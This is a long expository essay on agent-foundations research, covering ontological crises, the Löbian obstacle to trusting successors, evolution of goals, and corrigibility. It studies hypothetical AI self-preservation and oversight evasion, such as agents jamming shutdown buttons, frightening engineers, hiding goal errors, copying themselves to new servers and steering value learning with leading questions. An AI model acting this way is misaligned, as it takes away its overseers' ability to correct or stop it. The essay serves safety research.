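Suppose a heating controller has learned classical physics, and its goal is to keep the atoms in a room moving at a certain average speed. If it then learns quantum mechanics, its new model of the room may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, so its utility function no longer applies to anything in the model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of states and objects an agent uses to model the world. The controller can't compare plans until it has translated its goal into the new terms.

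Only an agent with an explicit utility function can have such a crisis. An observer who summarises the controller's choices with an as-if function can fit a new function. An agent could also avoid the problem by defining its utility over its own observations, which keep the same form whatever model it adopts. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the room rather than the thermometer reading, which the agent might manipulate.

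Instead, he looks for a translation between the two models. Let U be the utility function over the states of the old model, and let φ(o | s) be the probability that state s of the new model corresponds to state o of the old one. The new state's utility is then

U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o).

To find φ, de Blanc also constructs a translation from the old model to the new one. If the two translations are good, the agent can predict the result of an action in one model by translating its situation into the other, making the prediction there and translating back. The models should also predict the same observations. A program searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total mismatch, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.

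In de Blanc's example, a robot believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. Ten runs of the search, each from a random starting point, found several different solutions that no small adjustment could improve. This was the best:

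| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

With this translation the robot assigns 1 to the fifth cell and 0 to the others, so it goes to the right end. That seems sensible, but de Blanc concedes that one might, at a stretch, send it to the fourth cell, since the corridor is longer than expected. In the old model, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same cell, and the utility function gave that cell a 1 without recording which description mattered. If the designers wanted the robot to guard a door at the end of the corridor, it should go to the fifth cell, but if they wanted it under a lamp three steps from the entrance, it should go to the fourth. De Blanc's criterion selects the fifth because of what the robot would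 observe there, which may have nothing to do with what the designers wanted. The criterion is therefore a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

The middle cell causes a further problem. Suppose the robot's goal had been to stand in the second cell. Its new utilities would be 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. If it were in the middle and stepping left carried a penalty of 0.6, it would stay where it was, because 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 is less than 0.503. If the translation had matched the middle cell to the old third cell, the robot would have moved. Wanting to preserve its goal doesn't help the robot choose between these translations, because it needs a translation before it can apply its present utility function to the new corridor.

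Before switching the agent on, programmers could specify how to translate its goal into every model it might adopt. The agent would then have a complete utility function and face no crisis, but it would also have a reason to protect any mistake in the translation. De Blanc calls his own method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and large models would require too much computation.

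### Approving a successor one cannot predict

Even if its concepts stay the same, an agent may have trouble passing its goal on to a more capable successor. If a chess program could work out every move a much stronger program would make, it could play just as well itself, so any confidence in the stronger program has to rest on more general grounds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions. Researchers call this problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

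Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, looked for agents that would approve building very similar agents with similar goals. Those agents would approve others in turn, forming a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. Like a Gödel machine, the agents in their basic model need a proof before they act.

Imagine a warehouse robot that uses a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules of inference that includes ordinary arithmetic. The robot performs an action b only if T proves that b is safe. It is considering whether to switch on a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. Write □P for "T proves P". The robot might reason as follows:

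1. If the successor does b, then T proves that b is safe, or □safe(b).
2. Whatever T proves is true, so □safe(b) → safe(b).
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The second step looks harmless, since the robot already relies on T for its own actions. But T usually can't prove it. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if such a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. In symbols, with T ⊢ P meaning that T proves P,

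if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

So the robot can complete the second step for an action only if it can already prove that action safe. If T proved the second step for every action, it would also prove that driving off the loading dock is safe. To approve the successor, the robot would have to prove in advance, for each possible action, either that it is safe or that the successor won't take it. This largely defeats the purpose of building a successor that can find proofs the robot can't. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

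The proof of Löb's theorem assumes that T proves □P → P and uses a self-referential sentence L, equivalent to □L → P.

1. If T proves L, it also proves □L → P, because the two are equivalent.
2. If T proves L, it also proves □L, because it can check its own proofs.
3. So if T proves L, it proves P. T can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves □L → □P.
4. Combining this with the assumption, T proves □L → P. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
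5. By step 3, T proves P.

The simplest repair is to give the robot a stronger system than its successor. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. A robot that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T. But Löb's theorem also applies to T₁, so the robot can't approve a successor that uses T₁. If T₂ adds the same kind of axiom about T₁, and T₃ adds one about T₂, then a robot that starts with T₃ can have successors that use T₂, T₁ and then T, but the last can't approve another that uses T. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor, so it may have to refuse actions that its predecessor knew to be safe.

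An agent may have this problem even if it never builds a new machine, because its later self is a kind of successor. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a MIRI workshop, most proof-based agents with a strong safety requirement would want to destroy themselves, because they can't prove that they will be safe in the future.

### What the ways round the obstacle give up

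One proposed solution, Marcello's Waterfall (named after Marcello Herreshoff), allows an endless chain of agents, each of which trusts the next. However, an agent in the chain can't trust an exact copy of itself, so it has to modify itself at every step. The chain can also put off its goal forever. Suppose the goal is for some agent to press a button eventually. The first agent leaves the job to its successor because it expects a later agent to press the button. Every later agent reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

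A comment on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traces the mistake to a chain of inferences with no starting point, in which each agent relies on the next rather than on an actual press of the button. If the chain of agents has to end, somebody will press it. Discounting also helps, because with a discount factor of 0.9, pressing the button now is worth 1, leaving it to the next agent is worth at most 0.9, and never pressing it is worth 0. The paradox is therefore mainly a problem for agents that want something to happen but don't care when.

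A modified version, the Consistency Waterfall, avoids the paradox by letting an agent trust its own reasoning only about goals that require every case to pass a mechanical check, such as "no crate ever falls". This excludes goals such as "someone eventually presses the button".

Model polymorphism, also called parametric polymorphism, lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself, but only about later decisions. The designers must divide the safety requirement into separate requirements for each time step. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* describes an extension that also allows goals such as "do this eventually, but choose a deadline later", though some goals remain hard to express. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented model polymorphism in higher-order logic, a formal language for checking proofs by computer, so that a system could use this reasoning repeatedly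 to verify replacements for itself.

An agent that trusts only later decisions can waste effort. Suppose the warehouse robot sees an exact copy of itself in the same situation spend an hour proving that an action is safe and then take it. With model polymorphism, the robot can't rely on the copy's conclusion and has to repeat the work. One commenter on *Vingean Reflection* thought this was right, because if the robot could rely on its copies, someone could tell it that it was about to take some action, and it would conclude that the action must be safe. The post's author replied by stipulating that the copy had reached its decision independently.

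An agent can also have trouble trusting its own notes. If it proves a theorem, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later, it can infer that it once proved the theorem but not that the theorem is true. Nik Weaver proposed that an agent be willing to *act* on "T proves P" as if it were P, without adding a rule to its logic that infers P from "T proves P". This solves the notebook problem but not the original obstacle. The agent knows that its successor will have a proof for its action, but it can't tell how many layers of "T proves that T proves" that proof will involve. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests limiting what the successor may do, for example by letting it think but not act, or by protecting parts of the machine's code from rewriting. Such limits remove some of the power that made a successor worth building.

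*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that have consistent beliefs and good evidence for them, but don't always know whether they know something. This rules out the second step of Löb's proof, so Löb's theorem can't be derived in the logic. Even without the theorem, such an agent still needs a positive reason to trust a successor's beliefs before approving that successor.

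Hibbard questions whether proof is worth these sacrifices. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he points out that a proof-based agent must still assume probabilities for its observations and for the reliability of its memory, so its proofs about the outside world are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This is a good objection to the idea that a proof can guarantee crates will never fall. It is weaker against proofs about the successor's code, since an agent can prove that a program follows a rule and still be uncertain whether the hardware will work.

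### Trust without proof

An agent that reasons with probabilities can avoid the Löbian obstacle. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails when a high probability takes the place of proof. Suppose an agent gives a statement P a probability of at least 0.99. To avoid paradoxes, the agent can know this only approximately. It can be sure that it gives P at least 0.989, or 0.9899, but not 0.99 itself. The second step of Löb's proof then loses a tiny amount of certainty that later steps can't recover.

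A counterexample confirms that Löb's theorem fails for probabilities. Let F be a contradiction. The agent can prove that it gives F a probability below 0.01. It can therefore prove "if I give F a probability of at least 0.99, then F is true", because the condition is false. If the theorem held, the agent would have to accept F.

This removes the obstacle without showing how to build an agent that trusts its successors. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* cautions that researchers would first need a version of the theory that a computer can run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. *Vingean Reflection* adds that Paul Christiano's theory of this kind has its own version of the procrastination paradox. Using probabilities also complicates cooperation. Two proof-based agents can use Löb's theorem to reach agreement by reasoning about each other's proofs, but *Probabilistic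 Payor Lemma?* notes that these results don't carry over directly to probabilities and explores a different lemma as a possible replacement.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives preliminary proofs of tiling for agents that maximise expected utility. In the paper, one agent trusts another, relative to a set of possible modifications, if it wouldn't prefer to make any of them given the chance to modify the other. A property tiles if an agent that has it trusts its later selves.

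Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever an agent would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An ordinary agent that sees heads will refuse to pay, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite itself to pay. An updateless agent pays, much as a resolute chooser keeps to its plan, so it has no need to rewrite itself.

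Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is one without it that produces the same outward behaviour. For example, a robot could pretend to solder its own circuits and then act as if it had really done so. If utility depends only on behaviour, a condition Demski and colleagues call fairness, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Fairness fails for the paperclip maker that visibly changed its values to win a partner's cooperation.

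An agent that chooses its whole policy at once never has to trust a later decision. Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying for that reason, so they turn to an agent that makes one decision at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must twice choose between pressing a red button and a green one, and forgets the first press before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other press will be red with probability q, pressing red has an expected value of $5q and pressing green $10(1 − q), so it will press red whenever q is above two thirds. It would do better if it rewrote itself to choose both presses together.

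Assuming no such coordination problems arise, they prove that this agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself either. The agent needs to know only that its later action will follow its decision rule, not what that action will be. Proof-based agents struggled to establish this kind of general trust.

The theorem makes other strong assumptions. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one observation and may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and admit that the assumption comes close to requiring the predictions they wanted to avoid.

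A more realistic agent would also be uncertain about the results of calculations it hasn't finished. Demski and colleagues suggest starting from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and improving them over time. But its early probabilities can be almost anything, so an updateless agent that relied on them would follow nearly arbitrary commitments. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that further conditions would solve this problem. In 2026, *Abram Demski*, a page on the research Demski supervises at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, still describes an agent's trust in itself as the simpler but "already difficult" starting case. The eventual aim is to explain when people can justifiably trust AI systems.

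### Limits that remain for learners

The Löbian obstacle applies only to agents that demand proof and want to approve successors whose proof systems are at least as strong as their own. An agent that learns from experience has other limits. Demski and colleagues point out that it can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any finite time it has seen only some of the consequences, and a disaster could still follow a thousand successful days with a new program.

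*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) shows that a successful first change may not reveal whether an agent can keep improving. A harness is the code that connects a language model to its tasks and tools. The paper constructs two cases with the same model, initial agent and evaluation of the first change. In both, that change raises the expected reward by a quarter. In one case the next change raises it by another quarter, while in the other no later change improves it. An evaluator would therefore need evidence about how good the successor is at improving itself, as well as how well it does its tasks.

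More testing can't always solve this. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies limits on checking whether a proposed modification is an improvement. One obstacle is self-reference. Suppose a program can always tell whether a modification makes an agent better. Someone could write a modification that runs the checker on its own code, then makes the agent worse if the checker approves it and better if the checker rejects it. The checker would be wrong either way. The paper argues that better measures of performance can't remove this limit, and that designers have to restrict the computation instead, for instance by limiting how long evaluations run and allowing only finitely many proposals. The limit applies to any computable checker that must always be right, whether it uses proofs or statistics. A learner that accepts some mistakes can still use an imperfect checker.

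Learners that keep increasing their capacity by editing themselves can also lose the ability to benefit from correction. Wang and colleagues' limit on capacity prevents this, but it may also prevent learners from adopting a better model of the world.

A learner that does adopt a better model may then have an ontological crisis, which probabilities don't solve either. Suppose the robot in the four-cell corridor builds a successor that knows there are five cells. The robot may be almost certain that its successor will pursue whatever goal it is given, but must still decide whether that goal should be the fourth cell or the fifth.

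## How selection can change utility functions

A robot that has decided which cell its successor should guard still has to copy that decision correctly, and so does every successor after it. Suppose that each copying has a 0.1% chance of altering the goal, independently of the rest. The chance that the goal comes through 1,000 copyings unaltered is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Even if every robot in the line wants to preserve its goal, the original goal will probably disappear. The altered robots won't restore it, because each judges changes by its current goal.

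If each robot compares its copy with the original and catches 99 errors in 100, the chance of an altered goal falls from 0.1% to 0.001% per copying, and the goal survives 1,000 copyings with probability 0.99. According to the philosophers Boudry and Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?*, proofreading and repair in living cells reduce DNA copying errors by a factor of at least 100. A robot could also store three versions of its goal, follow the majority, and at each copying correct any version that differs from the other two. If each version has a 0.1% chance of error per copying, two or more go wrong together about three times in a million, and the goal survives 1,000 copyings with probability 0.997. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a faulty checking routine might let the same error through every time.

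Selection can change which utility functions are common in a population even when every machine passes on its own without error. This is utility evolution. For example, a population might have 99 machines that want only paperclips and one that also wants more copies of itself. If machines with the second goal leave 10% more successors per generation than the others, the ratio of machines with that goal to machines without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. After 49 generations most machines have the second goal, although no machine has changed its utility function.

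The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. Goal preservation helps satisfy the third condition because it gives a machine's copies the same goals as the original. If copying scrambled every goal, a machine with the goal of copying itself would not pass that goal on, so selection could not make it more common.

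*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes how copying errors affect John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine. Damage to the parts that do the reproducing leaves the machine sterile, but descendants can inherit changes to an extra module. An explicit utility function could be such a module, since a machine whose utility function has changed to favor thumbtacks may still copy itself as well as before.

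### Utility functions that compete for material success

In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed what became known as the indirect evolutionary approach. Individuals choose whatever best satisfies their own utility functions, but their material payoffs, such as food or money, determine which utility functions spread. Unlike the paperclip maker that deliberately changed its values to win cooperation, these individuals inherit their utility functions.

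Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, apply the approach to a prisoner's dilemma with these material payoffs:

| | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating earns | 2 | 0 |
| Defecting earns | 4 | 1 |

Almost everyone in the population is selfish, meaning their utility equals their material payoff. They always defect, so each earns 1. A small share ε are reciprocators, who differ only in giving mutual cooperation a utility of 7. A reciprocator prefers to cooperate with someone who will cooperate (a utility of 7 instead of 4) and to defect against someone who will defect (1 instead of 0).

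Suppose first that people can see each other's preferences. Reciprocators defect against selfish people and earn 1. With each other they can cooperate and earn 2, so their average is

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 2 = 1 + ε.

Alger and Weibull print 2 − ε, which would be correct if ε were the share of selfish people. Either way, as long as reciprocators expect each other to cooperate, they earn more than selfish people and spread.

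When preferences are private, a reciprocator who expects other reciprocators to cooperate gets an expected utility of 7ε from cooperating and 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε from defecting. She therefore cooperates only if ε is above one quarter. While reciprocators are rare, they defect like everyone else and have no advantage. If they somehow reached 30% of the population and began to cooperate, they would earn 0.6 on average while selfish people earned 1.9, so their share would shrink.

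Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya generalised both halves of this result in 2007, for two-player games with finitely many options. When players can observe each other's preferences, behaviour is stable only if no other behaviour would earn everyone more if they all adopted it. When they can't, players in a stable population behave as selfish players would in equilibrium, whatever their utility functions.

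*Recent Developments in Evolution* treats the need to observe preferences as the approach's main difficulty. For the cooperative result, rare but reliable observation can matter more than constant but vague observation. If both players' preferences were visible in only one meeting in a hundred, reciprocators who cooperated in those meetings would still earn slightly more than 1. But Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, proved that when clues about preferences are almost uninformative, any equilibrium in which each player would lose by deviating, such as mutual defection, stays stable however often the clues appear.

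When preferences are visible, selection doesn't always favour kindness. Suppose two people contest a prize. If both fight, each loses 1; if only one fights, the fighter earns 4 and the other nothing; if both yield, each earns 2. Two selfish people will each fight with probability two thirds and earn two thirds on average. People who visibly love fighting will always fight, so selfish opponents yield to them. While these fighters are rare, they earn nearly 4 on average and spread, but as they spread they meet each other more often. Their share of the population settles at 10/13, where both types earn an average of 2/13, less than a quarter of what everyone earned before fighters appeared.

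Altruism and spite can spread in the same way. In Helmut Bester and Werner Güth's 1998 model, a person who puts in effort x while their partner puts in y earns (b − x)x + cxy. If c is positive, each benefits from the other's effort. With c = 0.5, the stable utility function puts a weight of three quarters on a person's own payoff and one quarter on the partner's. A rare altruist almost always meets selfish partners, but gains because they respond to extra effort with more of their own. Alex Possajennikov showed that the stable preference is spiteful if c is negative, as when two boats fish the same lake. The spiteful fisher gains because the other boat sees that he intends to fish hard and cuts back.

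Selection can favor unselfish preferences, even private ones, if similar people tend to meet, for instance because children settle near their parents. Suppose a rare person who always cooperates meets another such person with probability r. She earns 2r on average, so cooperators spread if r is above one half.

These models assume that people always play an equilibrium given their utility functions. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, argues that this artificially restricts what agents can do. Selfish agents might instead inherit a secret handshake, a rule of cooperating with anyone who gives a certain signal and defecting against everyone else. They would earn as much as the visible reciprocators. Material success depends on behaviour, so selection can favour either the handshake or the change of values, and an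 observer who sees only the cooperation can't tell which has spread.

### Why evolved creatures want more than descendants

People want food, warmth and company for their own sake. If reproduction decides which utility functions spread, one might instead expect every animal to care only about descendants and to eat only as a means to having them. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) points out that fertility fell as incomes rose in recent history. Given the chance, people traded possible children for other things.

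In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) argue that selection gave animals desires for things other than descendants because animals understand the world imperfectly. They prove that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would leave the most descendants by valuing only descendants. But an agent that misjudges its chances can leave more descendants if it also values certain actions directly. For example, only about 2% of random sexual encounters lead to a successful birth, and the figure varies with age and health. Mutation can easily strengthen or weaken a desire for sex, but it would take vastly longer to produce a brain born knowing those odds.

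In their model, an animal gets a utility of 1 from surviving to reproduce and y from eating. It eats if

y + δ > 0,

where δ is its own estimate of how much eating improves its chance of survival. Suppose that after years of plenty, the animal thinks that a meal guarded by a rival would reduce its chance by 0.03. Famine is likelier than it supposes, and the meal would really raise the chance by 0.05. With y = 0 it walks away, but with y = 0.04 it eats.

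A fixed taste for food can also cause mistakes. Suppose the same animal thinks that a hunting trip would reduce its chance by 0.03, and this time it is right, because it has learned a lot about hunting. With y = 0.04, it goes hunting anyway. No single value of y leads to the right choice in both cases, because δ is −0.03 in both. Now suppose instead that eating adds 0.02 to the animal's utility and leaving visible food uneaten reduces it by 0.02. Eating the meal in front of it then improves its utility by 0.04, which outweighs the 0.03 reduction it expects. A meal after the hunt would add only 0.02, so it stays at home.

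A diner may order the steak and still wish he had never smelled it. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this kind of temptation, which looks like a bias, is a useful feature of his utility function, because food within reach was once a clue that a person's judgement about eating was less reliable than their appetite. Their argument gives a reason to believe in the odd preference beyond the choice it explains, which a 0/1 function does not. But the argument only concerns what selection would favour, so someone who accepts it can still regret the steak.

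Rayo and Robson divide the knowledge differently. In their metaphor, Nature has learned over many generations that fatty food is valuable, while the individual knows where today's food is. Under certain conditions, the individual makes the best choice given both kinds of information if its utility function is the number of offspring plus a separate term for its actions. The extra term makes the individual value food for its own sake, so it would give up some expected offspring to get more food.

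An animal may also need to learn which foods are good, but it can learn little from its number of offspring. A parent with four children has only four results to learn from, though she has eaten thousands of meals. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, showed that individuals with a suitable utility function can adapt quickly to gambles whose odds they don't know. If their utility depends on nutrients rather than offspring, they have many more observations to learn from.

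These proxies can outlast the conditions that made them useful. A couple who use contraception never had the goal of having as many descendants as possible, so they are not failing at it. If they could rewrite their desires, the argument for goal preservation would give them a reason to keep the ones they have.

### Competition among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that selection will shape the goals of artificial systems too. Many developers build different systems, and competition between companies and between armies determines which features become common. Hendrycks expects the most successful systems to take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls traits selfish if they expand AI systems' influence at people's expense. By that definition, a system that helps engineers build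 smarter successors that are harder to understand is selfish even if it does not want influence. Competition could therefore spread selfish traits without spreading an explicit goal of gaining power.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness, killing or refusing to breed from those that attack people. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, the outcome depends on what those people want. The systems could still be dangerous, since an army may want lethal ones, just as some breeders want fighting dogs.

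A capable system might work out what its breeders want and hide its selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Chance or training could produce some initial selfishness, and a good deceiver might pass behavioural tests as easily as an honest system. But selection would spread the hidden aims only if deceivers did better than honest systems.

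The dispute continued in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. A press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that AI systems could pass on improvements acquired during use, without waiting for lucky mutations. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry considers natural selection a more convincing route to selfish machines than instrumental convergence, but places today's systems firmly in the breeder scenario. In *What Does AI Want?*, he also relies on the engineer Eric Drexler's remark that selection in machine learning acts on parameters and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive.

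Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that even breeders can go wrong, because they can test a very complex system only by observing its behaviour. A system that fails disastrously once in a million uses has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They grant that this ability did not evolve. Self-copying would supply the reproduction that an ecosystem needs, but selection would also require the copies to differ in heritable ways that affect how many more copies they make. Boudry and Friederich agree that systems competing like this outside human control would be a grave danger.

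Error correction protects goals less well here than in the copying calculation. A company can check that two copies of a model are identical, but a new version is supposed to differ from the old one, so the same check can't detect an accidental change of goal. If each new version had a 5% chance of altering a particular goal, that goal would survive 20 versions with probability 0.36, about the same as for the robots' 1,000 unchecked copyings. Boudry and Friederich stress that engineers also make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from rivals, which mixes the lines of descent and weakens the comparison with natural selection. Engineers who plan ahead can preserve a goal, but only if they can tell when it has changed.

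Selection among rivals also stops if one system becomes powerful enough to prevent rivals from arising. Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would be the main worry if a system improved itself fast enough to do this, since it would plan its own changes. The system might still have to check its own copies for altered goals. If each copying had a 0.001% chance of altering the goal, a million separate lines of 1,000 copyings each would end with about 10,000 altered goals. Any of these that led to faster copying could spread until the dominant system found and deleted the altered copies.

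## Agents designed to accept changes to their goals

A system that deletes altered copies of itself will also resist its designers if they find they gave it the wrong goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that this holds even if the system understands the mistake. A paperclip machine that learns its engineers meant to ask for thumbtacks still has a reason to hide the error, or to act as if it wanted thumbtacks until nobody can stop it. *Towards shutdownable agents* adds that such an agent could copy itself to new servers.

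A corrigible agent is disposed not to resist correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, says designers need corrigibility because they may specify the wrong goal, fail to instil the right one in training, or change their minds.

One remedy is to penalise the machine for deceiving people or blocking its off switch. Soares and colleagues object that a machine with a reason to keep its goal will search for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather remove the reason. Most attempts to do so give up one of the premises of the argument for goal preservation, which are that an agent's later actions depend on its later goals, that it foresees this, that it judges possible futures by its present goals, and that it has no overriding desire about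 what its goals should be.

### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues study the simplest correction, a button that switches the agent off. The agent acts, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The programmers have a normal utility function U_N, which may contain mistakes, and a function U_S that rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into a function U that meets five conditions:

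- The agent shuts down if they press the button.
- It has no reason to stop them from pressing it.
- It has no reason to press the button itself or get them to press it.
- It builds helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose the paperclip machine will make 10 paperclips if it keeps running, and the engineers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. By giving up one paperclip, the machine can jam the button and cut that chance to 10%. If U_S gives 1 for shutting down, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 and jamming it is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, so the machine jams it. If U_S gave 100 for shutting down, the machine would have a reason to frighten the engineers into pressing the button.

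### Utility indifference

Armstrong proposed a correction that makes the agent indifferent to the button. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, an agent that takes a first action a scores U_N if nobody presses and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

| First action | Score if not pressed | U_S if pressed | f(a) | Score if pressed |
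|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Jam it | 9 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

Leaving the button alone is now worth 10 and jamming it is worth 9, however likely the engineers are to press it. The machine won't give up any utility to change that likelihood. Once they press the button, f(a) is a constant, so the machine does best by shutting down.

This design drops the premise that the agent judges possible futures by its present goals. The agent scores a future in which someone presses the button by what it would have achieved if nobody had. Its beliefs are accurate, but until someone presses the button, it acts like a U_N maximiser that is certain nobody ever will.

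For the same reason, the machine won't give up any paperclips to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and adding safety code that stops the machinery when the button is pressed would mean making 0.01 fewer paperclips. If the machinery keeps running after a press, U_S is −1,000. Without the safety code, the correction is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the machine still scores 10 after a press. With the code it scores 9.99, so it leaves the code out.

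The agent may also press its own button after bad luck. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent can build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10, and the compensation makes the pressed case worth 10 too. An agent that can't reach the button might instead plan to do something destructive after bad news, so that people would press it. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this. They expect the neglect of safety code to be harder to fix because it comes from the compensation itself.

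Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extends the method from shutdown to changes of goal. When an authorised signal tells the agent to switch from utility function u to v, its new function is

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch).

The agent pursues only the utility function u before the signal and only v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or hastening the change. But it plans as if the change will never come. A paperclip maker that is about to become a thumbtack maker would melt down a million thumbtacks to make one more paperclip. It would also postpone a paperclip job until after the switch if the job would yield more then, even though it will no longer want to do the job.

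### Learning what to value

In value learning, the agent has one fixed utility function and treats what people tell it as evidence about what that function rewards. It chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(w | a) · Σ P(u is correct | w) · u(w),

where the first sum runs over possible worlds w and the second over candidate utility functions u.

In Armstrong's example, an agent doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and considers the two equally likely. It can either bake one cake or kill three people, and it can ask a programmer first. If it asks, it will do the right thing in either case, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to kill three people, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it asks.

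A small change in the design reverses this. Suppose the agent's present utility function is the average of the two candidates, and the answer will *replace* that function. A realistic agent judges its later actions by the average, under which one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, less than the 1.5 it gets by not asking. If the programmer is going to volunteer the answer anyway, the agent would give up as much as 0.5 in expected utility to rewrite itself into an agent that ignores the answer, stops learning and keeps the average permanently.

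Even the agent that asked can have a reason to steer what it learns. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", but it still gives cake and death equal probability of being the right goal until it hears the answer. Asking now has an expected utility of 1 and not asking 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it could make three cakes or one death instead, asking would have an expected utility of 3, and it would give up as much as 1.5 to get the answer. An agent like this might ask people leading questions, or wait until they were tired before asking.

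Armstrong's remedy is a rule called conservation of expected ethics, under which no action may change the agent's expected probability for each candidate goal. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must therefore already believe that cake is right. The rule must also hold given any other fact, because otherwise the agent can still have a reason to avoid the answer. Suppose it can make three of one thing or one of the other, doesn't yet know which is easier to make, and expects to hear that the harder one is right. Its expected probability for cake stays at one half, but the utility it expects falls from 1.5 to 1 if it listens, so it would rather not. Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that obeys the stronger rule, or whether the rule is too strict to be useful.

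Value learning keeps all four premises. The agent keeps its goal, and correction helps it achieve that goal. Hudson cites a 2017 result, the off-switch game, in which an agent that is trying to serve a person but is unsure what they want accepts shutdown, because it infers from the request that stopping is best. This may fail when the agent and the person each have only part of the information. It also does not help if the designers got the learning rule wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to involve. It would willingly learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

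### Holtman's car factory

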